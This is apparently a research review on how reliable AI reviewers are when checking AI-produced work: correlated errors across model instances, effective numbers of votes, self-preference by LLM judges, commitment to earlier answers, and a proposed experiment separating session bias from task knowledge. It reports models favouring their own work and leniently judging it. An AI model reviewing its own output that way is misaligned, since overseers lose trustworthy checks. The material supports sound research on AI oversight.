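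Suppose a model's estimates are 0.2 too high overall, its estimates of the coffee are 1.5 too high on average, and one instance's estimate is 1.6 too high. That instance's error is the sum of an overall bias of 0.2, a shared error of 1.3 and a residual of 0.1. If another instance has a residual of −0.1, averaging the two estimates cancels the residuals, but the result is still 1.5 too high.

Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions before any instance saw another's answer. The residuals of two instances of the same model were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.010 and +0.032. Fresh instances are independent in this sense, but they can still share the model's bias, and adding more instances doesn't remove it.

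Fortuna and Bertalanič write A for the variance of the shared error across questions and B for the average variance of the residuals. The proportion of the variance that comes from shared error is

ρ = A / (A + B)

The median ρ across the models was 0.906, so about nine tenths of the variation in error came from errors that all instances of a model shared.

### What thirty answers are worth

Averaging the answers of N instances divides the variance of the residuals by N but leaves the shared error as it was, so the remaining variance is A + B/N. The effective number of answers, N_eff, is the number of fully independent answers that would reduce the variance by the same amount:

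(A + B) / N_eff = A + B/N

Solving for N_eff gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For thirty instances and a ρ of 0.906, N_eff is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.27, or 1.10, so thirty answers give hardly more information than one. Further instances would add almost nothing, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.10.

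The measured gains were just as small. Teams of thirty reduced the average size of the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

Making the instances more varied didn't help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, the spread of the answers roughly quadrupled, but a team's error changed by about 1% at most. After two rounds of debate, in which the instances read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread fell by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. Instances that revised their answers alone gained at least as much as those that debated. Letting several reviewers discuss an artifact until they agree may therefore make their verdict more unanimous but no more accurate.

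All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the turning point at around one or two million. This tendency explained a median of only 17% of the shared variance. Most of the shared variance came from errors specific to each question, which are harder to predict and correct.

These figures do not transfer directly to the models people use for review. Eleven of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, none had more than 72 billion, and all ran with reasoning switched off. ρ also depends on the questions. It was lower, at 0.763, on a small set of questions about how many objects a container holds, and on that set one model's teams of thirty reduced the error by 21.7%.

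### From estimates to lists of faults

Review also differs from estimation because nobody has to average the results. If only one reviewer in five reports a fault, the user can still check it. Chance differences between sessions are therefore more useful in review than in estimation, but shared blind spots still limit what repeated reviews can find.

Suppose a program has ten faults, and in any session a model has an 80% chance of finding each of five of them but never finds the other five. On average, one review finds four faults, two reviews find 4.8 between them, and thirty find five. If reviewers instead had a 40% chance of finding each of the ten faults, one review would also find four on average, but two would find 6.4 and thirty would find practically all ten. A single review has a recall of 40% in both cases, so its recall is not enough to predict how much a second review would add.

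The results of Song's trial, which used 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors, fall between these extremes. The second and third runs of fresh-session review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 37 and 29 errors, and together they found 45. If the two sets of findings had been independent, the third run would have been expected to add about 22 new errors, but it added only eight. Shared weights may not explain the whole shortfall, because some errors are easy for any reviewer to find. Determining how much is specific to one model requires comparing this overlap with the overlap between different models.

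### Song's trial with outside reviewers

Song made this comparison in the same study that audited the original trial. It distinguishes four kinds of independence that a reviewer can have from the session that did the work:

- Context independence: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the artifact.
- Temporal independence: the reviewer has no memory of earlier reviews of the artifact.
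- Structural independence: the reviewer is not subordinate to the session that did the work.
- Model independence: the reviewer is a different model.

A fresh instance can have every kind of independence except model independence. Song tested what a different model adds by having GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 artifacts, with and without the original request. These models wrote 540 reviews, in addition to the 360 by Opus.

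When the same model wrote two reviews, both reviews found 52–62% of the planted errors that either found. When Opus wrote one and an outside model wrote the other, both found 37–46%. Changing the model seems to change which errors a reviewer finds, but Song's earlier comparison gave no sign that changing the session does. The overlap is only a rough indication in both comparisons.

Combining the findings of two reviews is a more practical test. Every reviewer in the table saw only the artifact. One GPT-5.4 review failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews uses 29 artifacts.

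| Two reviews combined | Artifacts | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice | 30 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 29 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 29 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found a larger share of the errors than two Opus reviews did, by a statistically significant 14 percentage points. But the study can't show whether this gain came from using a different model or a more capable one. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Opus found in two. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4.1 points, with a plausible range from 2.1 points behind to 10.3 ahead.

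The headline figure for the mixed pair is also at the top of its range. Depending on which runs Song combined, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0–42.7%. The scores come from the same automatic matching that made the original trial hard to interpret. Song also made the comparison using published data from another benchmark with older models. There, a mixed pair did only 0.5 points better than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could easily be chance.

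Even the mixed pair found fewer errors than two independent reviewers would have. The Opus review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 expected if their findings had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

An outside reviewer also has to be good at finding errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average F1 of 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, while a fresh Opus instance scored 28.6% without the request. The type of artifact seemed to matter too. On tutorials, all the outside reviewers scored higher than Opus in any condition, with F1 scores of 30.1–42.1% against 17.4–24.5%. On code, a fresh Opus instance scored highest, at 40.7%. Opus had written both the tutorials and the code, so a general blindness to its own errors can't explain the pattern.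 Each category contained only ten artifacts, and Song did not test the differences for statistical significance.

Outside models also have inherited errors. A keyword count, not checked by hand, attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that features or tools associated with the model that wrote the artifact did not exist. A team that switches to an outside reviewer may therefore miss fewer errors but spend more time refuting such objections.

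### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a larger panel of models is better, using nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct.

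Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of each pair of models. For nine models, Kish's formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best single member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the nine models made their usual errors independently, a majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Differences in question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

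All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because people often disagree about such sentences and the models may have shared a reasonable minority view. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth about two votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses. Neither task involves looking for faults in a piece of work, so the numbers for code review may differ.

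*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models, using questions from the same three collections. The number of effective votes hardly changed, at 1.97 to 2.23. But the result depends on the panel's purpose. The 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.75 people when the goal was to reproduce how people's answers divided among the options, and 4.2 to 6.5 people by a measure of how varied the models' errors were. So a panel can be quite varied and still have a majority that is often wrong.

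The same pattern appears in forecasting and law. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus roughly 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. By Kish's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

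For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of those 15 models gave the right answer, but the vote often discarded it. A fault that only one reviewer notices can be lost similarly, so the rule for merging reviewers' findings is important.

### Choosing a second model that differs

Whether two models share a developer is a poor predictor of whether they make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than two from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers and had an error correlation of 0.603.

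In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from the text that models write. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together. Compression software shortens repeated patterns, so two texts with similar structure compress to a smaller size together than two unrelated ones. They then corrected for response length and the characters used.

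Pairs of models whose responses shared less structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.216 after controls for capability and similarity of meaning. Teams of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams. A developer could use the method without knowing any correct answers, but Tieman and Markou have not tested it on review or on agents that use tools.

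A different model must also be accurate enough to be worth adding. In the estimation study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture did significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. Li, Yu and Li built panels of five or seven judges from the most accurate models, then replaced one or two that made much the same errors as the others. Accuracy rose by 0.1–1.1 points, even though the replacements were individually weaker. They selected and scored these panels on the same questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

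### Does a model prefer its own work in a new session?

Inherited bias can also affect how a reviewer judges what it notices. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured depends on the work appearing in the model's own turn, and a new session removes that condition. But a model may also favour its own way of writing or solving problems, even in a new session. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that on tasks with checkable answers, stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference matched better performance.

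One solution is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. The researchers compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven gave the same answer:

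Self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Since first place is rank 1, a positive difference means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The difference was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 places. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges usually ranked that answer highly too, so the difference was only 0.97 places. Without the comparison with other judges, its rankings would have suggested extreme self-preference.

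Ranking differs somewhat from review, because a reviewer normally decides whether a single artifact is good enough. The models also scored each answer from 0 to 5, with mixed results. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower, despite ranking them 2.22 places higher. These differences also reflect how strict each judge is in general. Ansari and colleagues have not completed the comparison with doctors' ratings, so it is unclear whether the models overrate their own answers or the other judges underrate them.

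A model may also approve its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate this cause from self-preference. They measured how often a judge chose its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the better one, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own answer than the replacement.

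On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often than another model's. Across all experiments, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The models were older and mostly small, and the larger ones tended to show more real self-preference.

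The remaining 89.6% is still a problem for someone who relies on a fresh reviewer. A model that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it, whoever wrote them. This may partly explain why models in *Verification Mirage* more readily accepted their own wrong answers. Telling a reviewer to be impartial would not help if it doesn't know the right answer. Asking it to reason at length before its verdict may not help much either. The 2025 study found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and some Qwen models became more biased.

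### Familiar text and the "self" label

The preference that remains after such controls may come from familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of older open models. Each judge rated responses from a smaller or larger model in its own family and from models in other families, but never its own responses. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Human ratings of quality didn't explain the difference.

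The judges also assigned each token in text from their own family about twice the probability, on average, that they assigned to tokens in text from other families. Taking this into account reduced the measured family preference by 61%. This statistical association doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, but it suggests that a fresh instance may favour a text simply because it reads like something the model would write. Switching to a smaller or larger model from the same family may therefore remove only part of the bias.

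In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each chose 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 as ingredients for a story, so none of the wording was their own. The models then rated the selections without being told which model had made each one. The researchers excluded two models that gave nearly every selection similar scores. Among the other eight, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Self-preference therefore seems to depend at least partly on style, although models may also have weaker preferences about a list of ingredients than about a finished text.

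The labels had a surprisingly strong effect in this study. Ratings averaged about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called a selection "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. Satla and Nagaraj had found a difference of only about 0.1 points, also on a seven-point scale. Story ingredients have no correct answer, so a label may influence their ratings more. In the medical study, by contrast, naming the author of every answer slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. For matters of taste, it is still safer not to tell a fresh instance who the author is.

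## How can an experiment tell session bias from task knowledge?

A new session starts without the model's earlier verdicts and the facts it gathered. To find out which loss mattered, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant. Researchers have done this with short questions and small pieces of code, but not yet with long working sessions.

### Hiding the model's earlier answer

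One method is to keep the task information the same and vary only whether the model can see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. In a second message, they gave the model advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". The first answer came from the same weights and the same question, so seeing it gave the model no new evidence about the city.

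The advice came with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. It agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, in which case it also read "xx". The baseline is a hidden answer with neutral advice. In the baseline, the model receives no new information between its two answers, so any change comes from chance or from the wording of the second message.

Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in every condition. The table shows how often it changed its first answer. The 12% figure is calculated from the averages.

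| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | close to 0% | 0% |
| Opposes the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The model's confidence is better evidence of bias than a drop in changes of mind, which is not a fault in itself because some of the changes in the baseline were random. Average confidence stayed the same in the baseline, as it should. When the model could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer rose by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had received no new information.

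Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying the answer it was shown. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's own. So the model did reconsider the question, although it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

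In another test, the experimenters told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed its answer about as often with that answer visible (33.2% of cases) as with it hidden (31.3%). This is surprising because written statements about authorship hardly affected how models rated patches in the tests by Khullar and colleagues. Such a statement may matter more when the answer is a single letter, which has no style for a model to recognise.

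An experimenter could treat a saved working session in the same way, masking every sentence that judges the work and leaving the file contents and test results. This is easy if verdicts and facts are in separate sentences. But a sentence such as "we decided no null check is needed here" may be a verdict, a fact or both, so masking it may remove task knowledge along with the commitment to the earlier decision.

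### Comparing the change with an ideal one

Hiding an answer shows that commitment has an effect, but not how far the model should have moved. Kumaran and colleagues therefore calculated what an ideal observer would believe according to Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence. If the model gives its first answer a probability p, and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other answer, the new probability should be:

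New confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model has 75% confidence in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy gives the opposite answer, the model's confidence should drop to 56%, so it should still keep its answer.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal observer. In the example, a reaction that strong would lower its confidence to about 27%, so it would switch answers when it should have kept its first one. Its reaction to agreeing advice was almost ideal, at 1.10 times the ideal observer's.

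Gemma thus gave too much weight to its own answer when it could see it, and too much weight to opposing advice. These errors pushed its confidence in opposite directions. When it could see its answer and the advice opposed it, they largely cancelled out, leaving its confidence about 0.09 too high. Hiding the answer made its confidence less accurate in this case, at 0.30 too low. A fresh reviewer with no stake in the design could have the same problem if it accepts every objection in its brief.

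GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but all these models are old. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested recent models with claims that contradicted their answers to factual questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus resisted the user far more often than Sonnet did, but it resisted the reliable source almost as often as it resisted the user. Half of the claims were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so a test that only counts how often a model resists would reward it for rejecting correct claims. A test of reviewers therefore needs both correct and incorrect histories.

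Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by how well it was supported at the time, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. Correctness alone doesn't show whether the change was justified, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can be true. The same standard is suitable for judging session bias.

An experiment can also keep a claim fixed and vary its support. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which models see the same number twice, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. Any shift in a model's answer toward the random number is bias. In a review experiment, the sentence "the caller never passes null" could appear as a guess in one history and after the model has read the caller in another. A reviewer that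 trusts the sentence equally in both histories is ignoring the reason for it.

### Discrimination and threshold in numbers

A reviewer that reports more faults may be better at recognising them or quicker to complain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for observers who must decide whether they have seen a faint signal, separates the two. It treats the reviewer as having some degree of suspicion about each artifact and reporting a fault when that suspicion exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies two of its standard measures to language models:

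d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

"Hits" is the share of faulty artifacts that the reviewer reports, and "false alarms" is the share of sound artifacts that it reports. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is discrimination, the distance between sound and faulty artifacts on the reviewer's scale of suspicion. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart. The second, c, locates the reviewer's threshold for reporting a fault relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to report faults, and a negative c means it reports them readily.

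Take three reviewers with invented results:

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the production session | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Fresh | 69% | 22% | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| Fresh, with the facts | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

For the first reviewer, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.28 and c is half of that. The fresh reviewer finds many more faults, but its d′ is almost the same, so the production session could get the fresh reviewer's results by lowering its threshold. The third reviewer finds more faults than either of the others without raising more false alarms than the first, which no change of threshold could achieve.

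F1 would be misleading here. With 100 faulty and 100 sound artifacts, the production session would score 62.5% and the fresh reviewer 72.3%, even though the fresh reviewer is no better at telling faulty artifacts from sound ones. Song's trial of fresh-session review relied on F1, and d′ can't be calculated from its data because every artifact contained errors. To measure d′, an experimenter also needs sound artifacts and a verdict on each one.

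These formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among faulty artifacts as among sound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) discusses how to handle unequal variation. Suppose some faults are glaring and others subtle, so the standard deviation is twice as large for faulty artifacts, and their average suspicion is 1.5 sound-group standard deviations above the sound group's average. If a reviewer lowered its threshold from one sound-group standard deviation above the sound group's average to the average itself, its d′ would fall from 1.25 to 0.75, although its discrimination had not changed. The experimenter can avoid this problem by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no and calculating AUROC, which requires no assumption about the spread.

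### Changing what the reviewer hears about the code

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. Some prompts attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others stressed the harm of false alarms or of missed vulnerabilities, or stated that an earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. A production session contains similar signals, especially earlier verdicts.

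The table shows the effect of the earlier verdict on three models. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Earlier verdict | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safe | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vulnerable | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3.3 | Safe | 28% | 23% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | Vulnerable | 69% | 68% | 0.05 | −0.48 |
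| GPT-5.2 | Safe | 90% | 89% | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | Vulnerable | 81% | 78% | 0.12 | −0.82 |

Claude found far more vulnerabilities when it was told that the code was vulnerable, but it also flagged far more harmless code. GPT-5.2 instead flagged less code after a verdict of "vulnerable". In both models, the threshold for flagging code shifted, but the ability to distinguish vulnerable code from harmless code hardly changed. Across all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, each additional percentage point in the hit rate came with an additional 0.994 points in the false alarm rate.

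However, the models were barely better than chance at this task to begin with, so the study could hardly have shown a loss of discrimination. When a reviewer has no discrimination, any prompt that changes its hit rate changes its false-alarm rate by the same amount. The study is still good evidence that such cues move the threshold.

In the same study, the wording of the task had the most consistent effect, with all eight models flagging more code when the prompt emphasised missed vulnerabilities. Every reviewer in a fresh-review experiment therefore needs the same instructions in the same language, which the reviewers in Song's trial did not have. An average effect near zero can also hide changes in individual cases. The author's identity seemed to make no difference to Claude's results on average, but Claude passed 12 vulnerable functions only under the senior engineer's name and 15 only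 under the junior developer's.

A reviewer may reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Mentioning the senior engineer made GPT-5.2 flag nine vulnerable functions that it had otherwise passed. It identified the actual vulnerability in two, was partly right about another two and was wrong about the other five. An experiment that scores only verdicts would count all nine as correct.

### When the faults are too easy

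Faults that every reviewer finds, or that none can recognise, don't help to separate session bias from task knowledge. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Some recommendations came with a description of how another AI had supposedly checked them, ranging from a short summary to a detailed account that falsely claimed verification. This resembles giving a fresh reviewer the production session's account of its work.

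False alarms rose from 39% without an account to 60% with the most detailed one. Hits stayed above 98%, so the detailed accounts did not make the reviewers gullible. Chen and colleagues report that d′ stayed about the same, at 2.42 and 2.68, and conclude that only the reviewers' threshold changed.

The published rates support this conclusion less well than they seem to. When a reviewer catches every fault, z(hits) is infinite, so researchers apply a correction, usually adding half a hit and one trial. The result then depends on a few misses. The models missed about four of 285 faulty recommendations without an account and none with the most detailed account. If they had also caught those four without an account, d′ would have fallen from about 3.2 without an account to 2.7 with the most detailed one, and the same false alarms would have looked like a loss of discrimination.

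For one model, Qwen3-Next 80B, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%, and d′, with the usual correction, fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. A reviewer that rejects all the faulty work and nearly all the sound work barely distinguishes the two. To separate discrimination from threshold, an experimenter should choose artifacts so that reviewers miss a fair number of faults and pass a fair number of sound artifacts.

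The study does show clearly that missing information can cause false alarms. In the conditions above, the customer reviews used as evidence did not name the restaurant they described. In about 60% of false alarms, the stated reason for rejection was the missing name. When Chen and colleagues added the names, that reason disappeared, and Qwen's false alarms under the most detailed account fell from 96% to 65%.

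### Which changes count as bias?

It would be convenient if session bias always moved the threshold and task knowledge always improved discrimination. In fact, either can do both.

A change of threshold may be justified. If missed faults and false alarms are equally costly, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes when

c = ln(share of sound artifacts / share of faulty artifacts) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, the production session's c of 0.64 in the invented example would be ideal if 31% of artifacts were faulty, and the fresh reviewer's 0.14 if 46% were. A session that has run the tests and seen them pass has good reason to expect fewer faults. Its higher threshold is then a use of task knowledge, even though it looks exactly like leniency in the table.

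Shahriar and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own study, that a junior developer's code may deserve closer inspection. They reply that closer inspection would not find faults in harmless code, yet false alarms rose almost as much as hits. This shows that the models did not get better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code, but it doesn't show that reporting more faults was irrational. A reviewer that expects more faults should report them more readily even if it is no better at detecting them. The cues were uninformative in this experiment because the same cue accompanied vulnerable and harmless code, but the models had no information showing this.

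Bias can also lower discrimination, as it did when GPT-5 rated its own patches in the tests by Khullar and colleagues. A false belief from the history lowers discrimination too if it makes a particular fault look harmless. The two measures describe how a judgement changed, but the experimenter can explain why it changed only by controlling what the reviewer knew.

### Predictable changes of belief

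Another method tests whether an observer could have predicted the direction in which a model's beliefs change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025) starts from a rule of rational belief. A reviewer that gives a patch a 70% chance of being correct, but expects further thought to raise this to 80%, should already give it 80%. Under this rule, new evidence may raise or lower the reviewer's belief, but the expected change is zero for every starting belief. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

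The score is the slope M in a regression over many questions:

Change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope, M, equals the covariance of the change and the starting belief, divided by the variance of the starting belief. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero and so is M. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With an M of 0.1, the gap between a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 30% widens by five percentage points on average.

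Six models reasoned about future events, opinions from a debating forum and whether a conference should accept a paper. When a single model reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference, as M averaged 0.072 with them and 0.075 without. Stronger entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts, but not with less accurate judgments of papers.

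This method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for designs and documents whose quality is hard to establish. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measures of sycophancy that also need no answer key, based on how far a model departs from Bayesian updating. But a Martingale Score is easy to misread, partly because beliefs are hard to measure. He and colleagues had a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimate after each step how likely the answer was to be yes, instead of asking the original models how sure they were.

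Random errors in these estimates push M down. If an estimate of the starting belief is too high by chance, the change from there will look too small. For a perfectly rational model, when the errors at the start and the end are independent, the measured score would be

M = −(variance of the error) / (variance of the starting belief + variance of the error)

If errors make up a tenth of the total variance, the score is −0.10, enough to hide entrenchment as strong as that found for opinions.

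Another kind of error has the opposite effect, making a rational model seem entrenched. In the published prompt, the second model receives all the reasoning steps together and fills in all its estimates at once. It has instructions to use only the steps up to each point, but if the conclusion influences its first estimate, the starting belief will lean towards the final one. He and colleagues found that other models and two people largely agreed with GPT-4o's estimates, but this does not rule out the error, since different judges can be influenced in the same way. An experimenter could avoid it by asking the model being tested for its estimate at each point, in a copy of the session that is then discarded.

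The rule also assumes that the starting beliefs are accurate on average. If a model starts by giving every patch a 50% chance of being good, but 80% of them are good, its average estimate should rise as it gathers evidence. An outsider could predict this rise even though the model has updated correctly.

For session bias, the constant in the regression may matter more than the slope. A session that becomes ten points more confident in every artifact, good or bad, has an M of zero, because the change doesn't depend on its starting confidence. An experimenter should also report the average change and check it against the share of artifacts that turn out sound. The proposition has to stay the same throughout, for example "this design will handle a thousand users", because confidence in "the code" may rightly rise if the model keeps improving it.

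### One review under four conditions

These methods can be combined in a single experiment. The following design is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it in full. It starts from real sessions in which a model has produced code or documents, with all their tool results, corrections and failed attempts. The histories should be the model's own, because self-attribution bias is weaker when an experimenter inserts someone else's work. The same model then reviews each artifact under four conditions:

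- **Own history:** the production session continues, with the history in the model's own turns.
- **Quoted record:** a fresh instance receives the same history word for word in a user message, described as the record of another developer's work.
- **Facts only:** a fresh instance receives a brief with the verified facts from the history, but no verdicts, plans or praise.
- **Artifact alone:** a fresh instance receives nothing else.

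The last message is identical in all four conditions. It contains the artifact and the review instructions, and the reviewer must reply with a verdict, the probability of a fault and the location of any fault. In the first round, reviewers should have no tools, because a reviewer that can open files may recover the facts its condition is supposed to withhold. A second round with tools would show how much of the disadvantage of lacking those facts remains in practice.

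The invented results below add a reviewer with the quoted record to the three from before.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Quoted record | 62% | 10% | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| Facts only | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Artifact alone | 69% | 22% | 1.27 | 0.14 |

The usual comparison, between the first row and the last, shows practically no difference in discrimination. The rows between them show three effects that nearly cancel. Presenting the history as the model's own lowers d′ by 0.31, the rest of the record lowers it by a further 0.54, and the facts raise it by 0.86. A team that saw only the first and last rows might conclude that the choice of session doesn't matter, even though a fresh session with a good brief would work best.

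### What each comparison isolates

The first two conditions contain the same information, so a difference between them measures the effect of ownership. If the model rates an artifact higher only because the history appears in its own turns, no fact can justify the change. The comparison can therefore reveal bias without an answer key, as in the experiment with hidden answers. Finding out whether the bias affects the threshold, discrimination or both still requires a key that classifies artifacts as sound or faulty.

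This comparison changes both the role of the text and the statement about its author, so it can't show which one matters. It also misses any bias that the history causes regardless of who wrote it, such as the effect of reading five times that the design is sound. The model may also be less lenient than usual even in the first condition, because the last message presents the artifact again as something to examine. An extra condition in which the user asks the production session to check its work, without pasting it in, would measure that effect.

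The difference in results between the quoted record and the facts-only brief shows how the rest of the history affects a reviewer. That effect includes persuasion by earlier verdicts, distraction, and length. To separate length from content, the experimenter can pad the brief with neutral text until it is as long as the record, much as Ding and colleagues did with filler. The comparison also requires a complete brief. If its writer overlooks a useful fact, the quoted record has an advantage that looks like a benefit of reading the whole history.

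For this reason, the second comparison needs an answer key for the history as well as for the artifact. Someone has to check each factual statement in the record against the files, the tests or the user's own words, and confirm that it was still true at the time of the review. The check cannot rely on the production session or its summary, because their errors are part of what the experiment is meant to detect.

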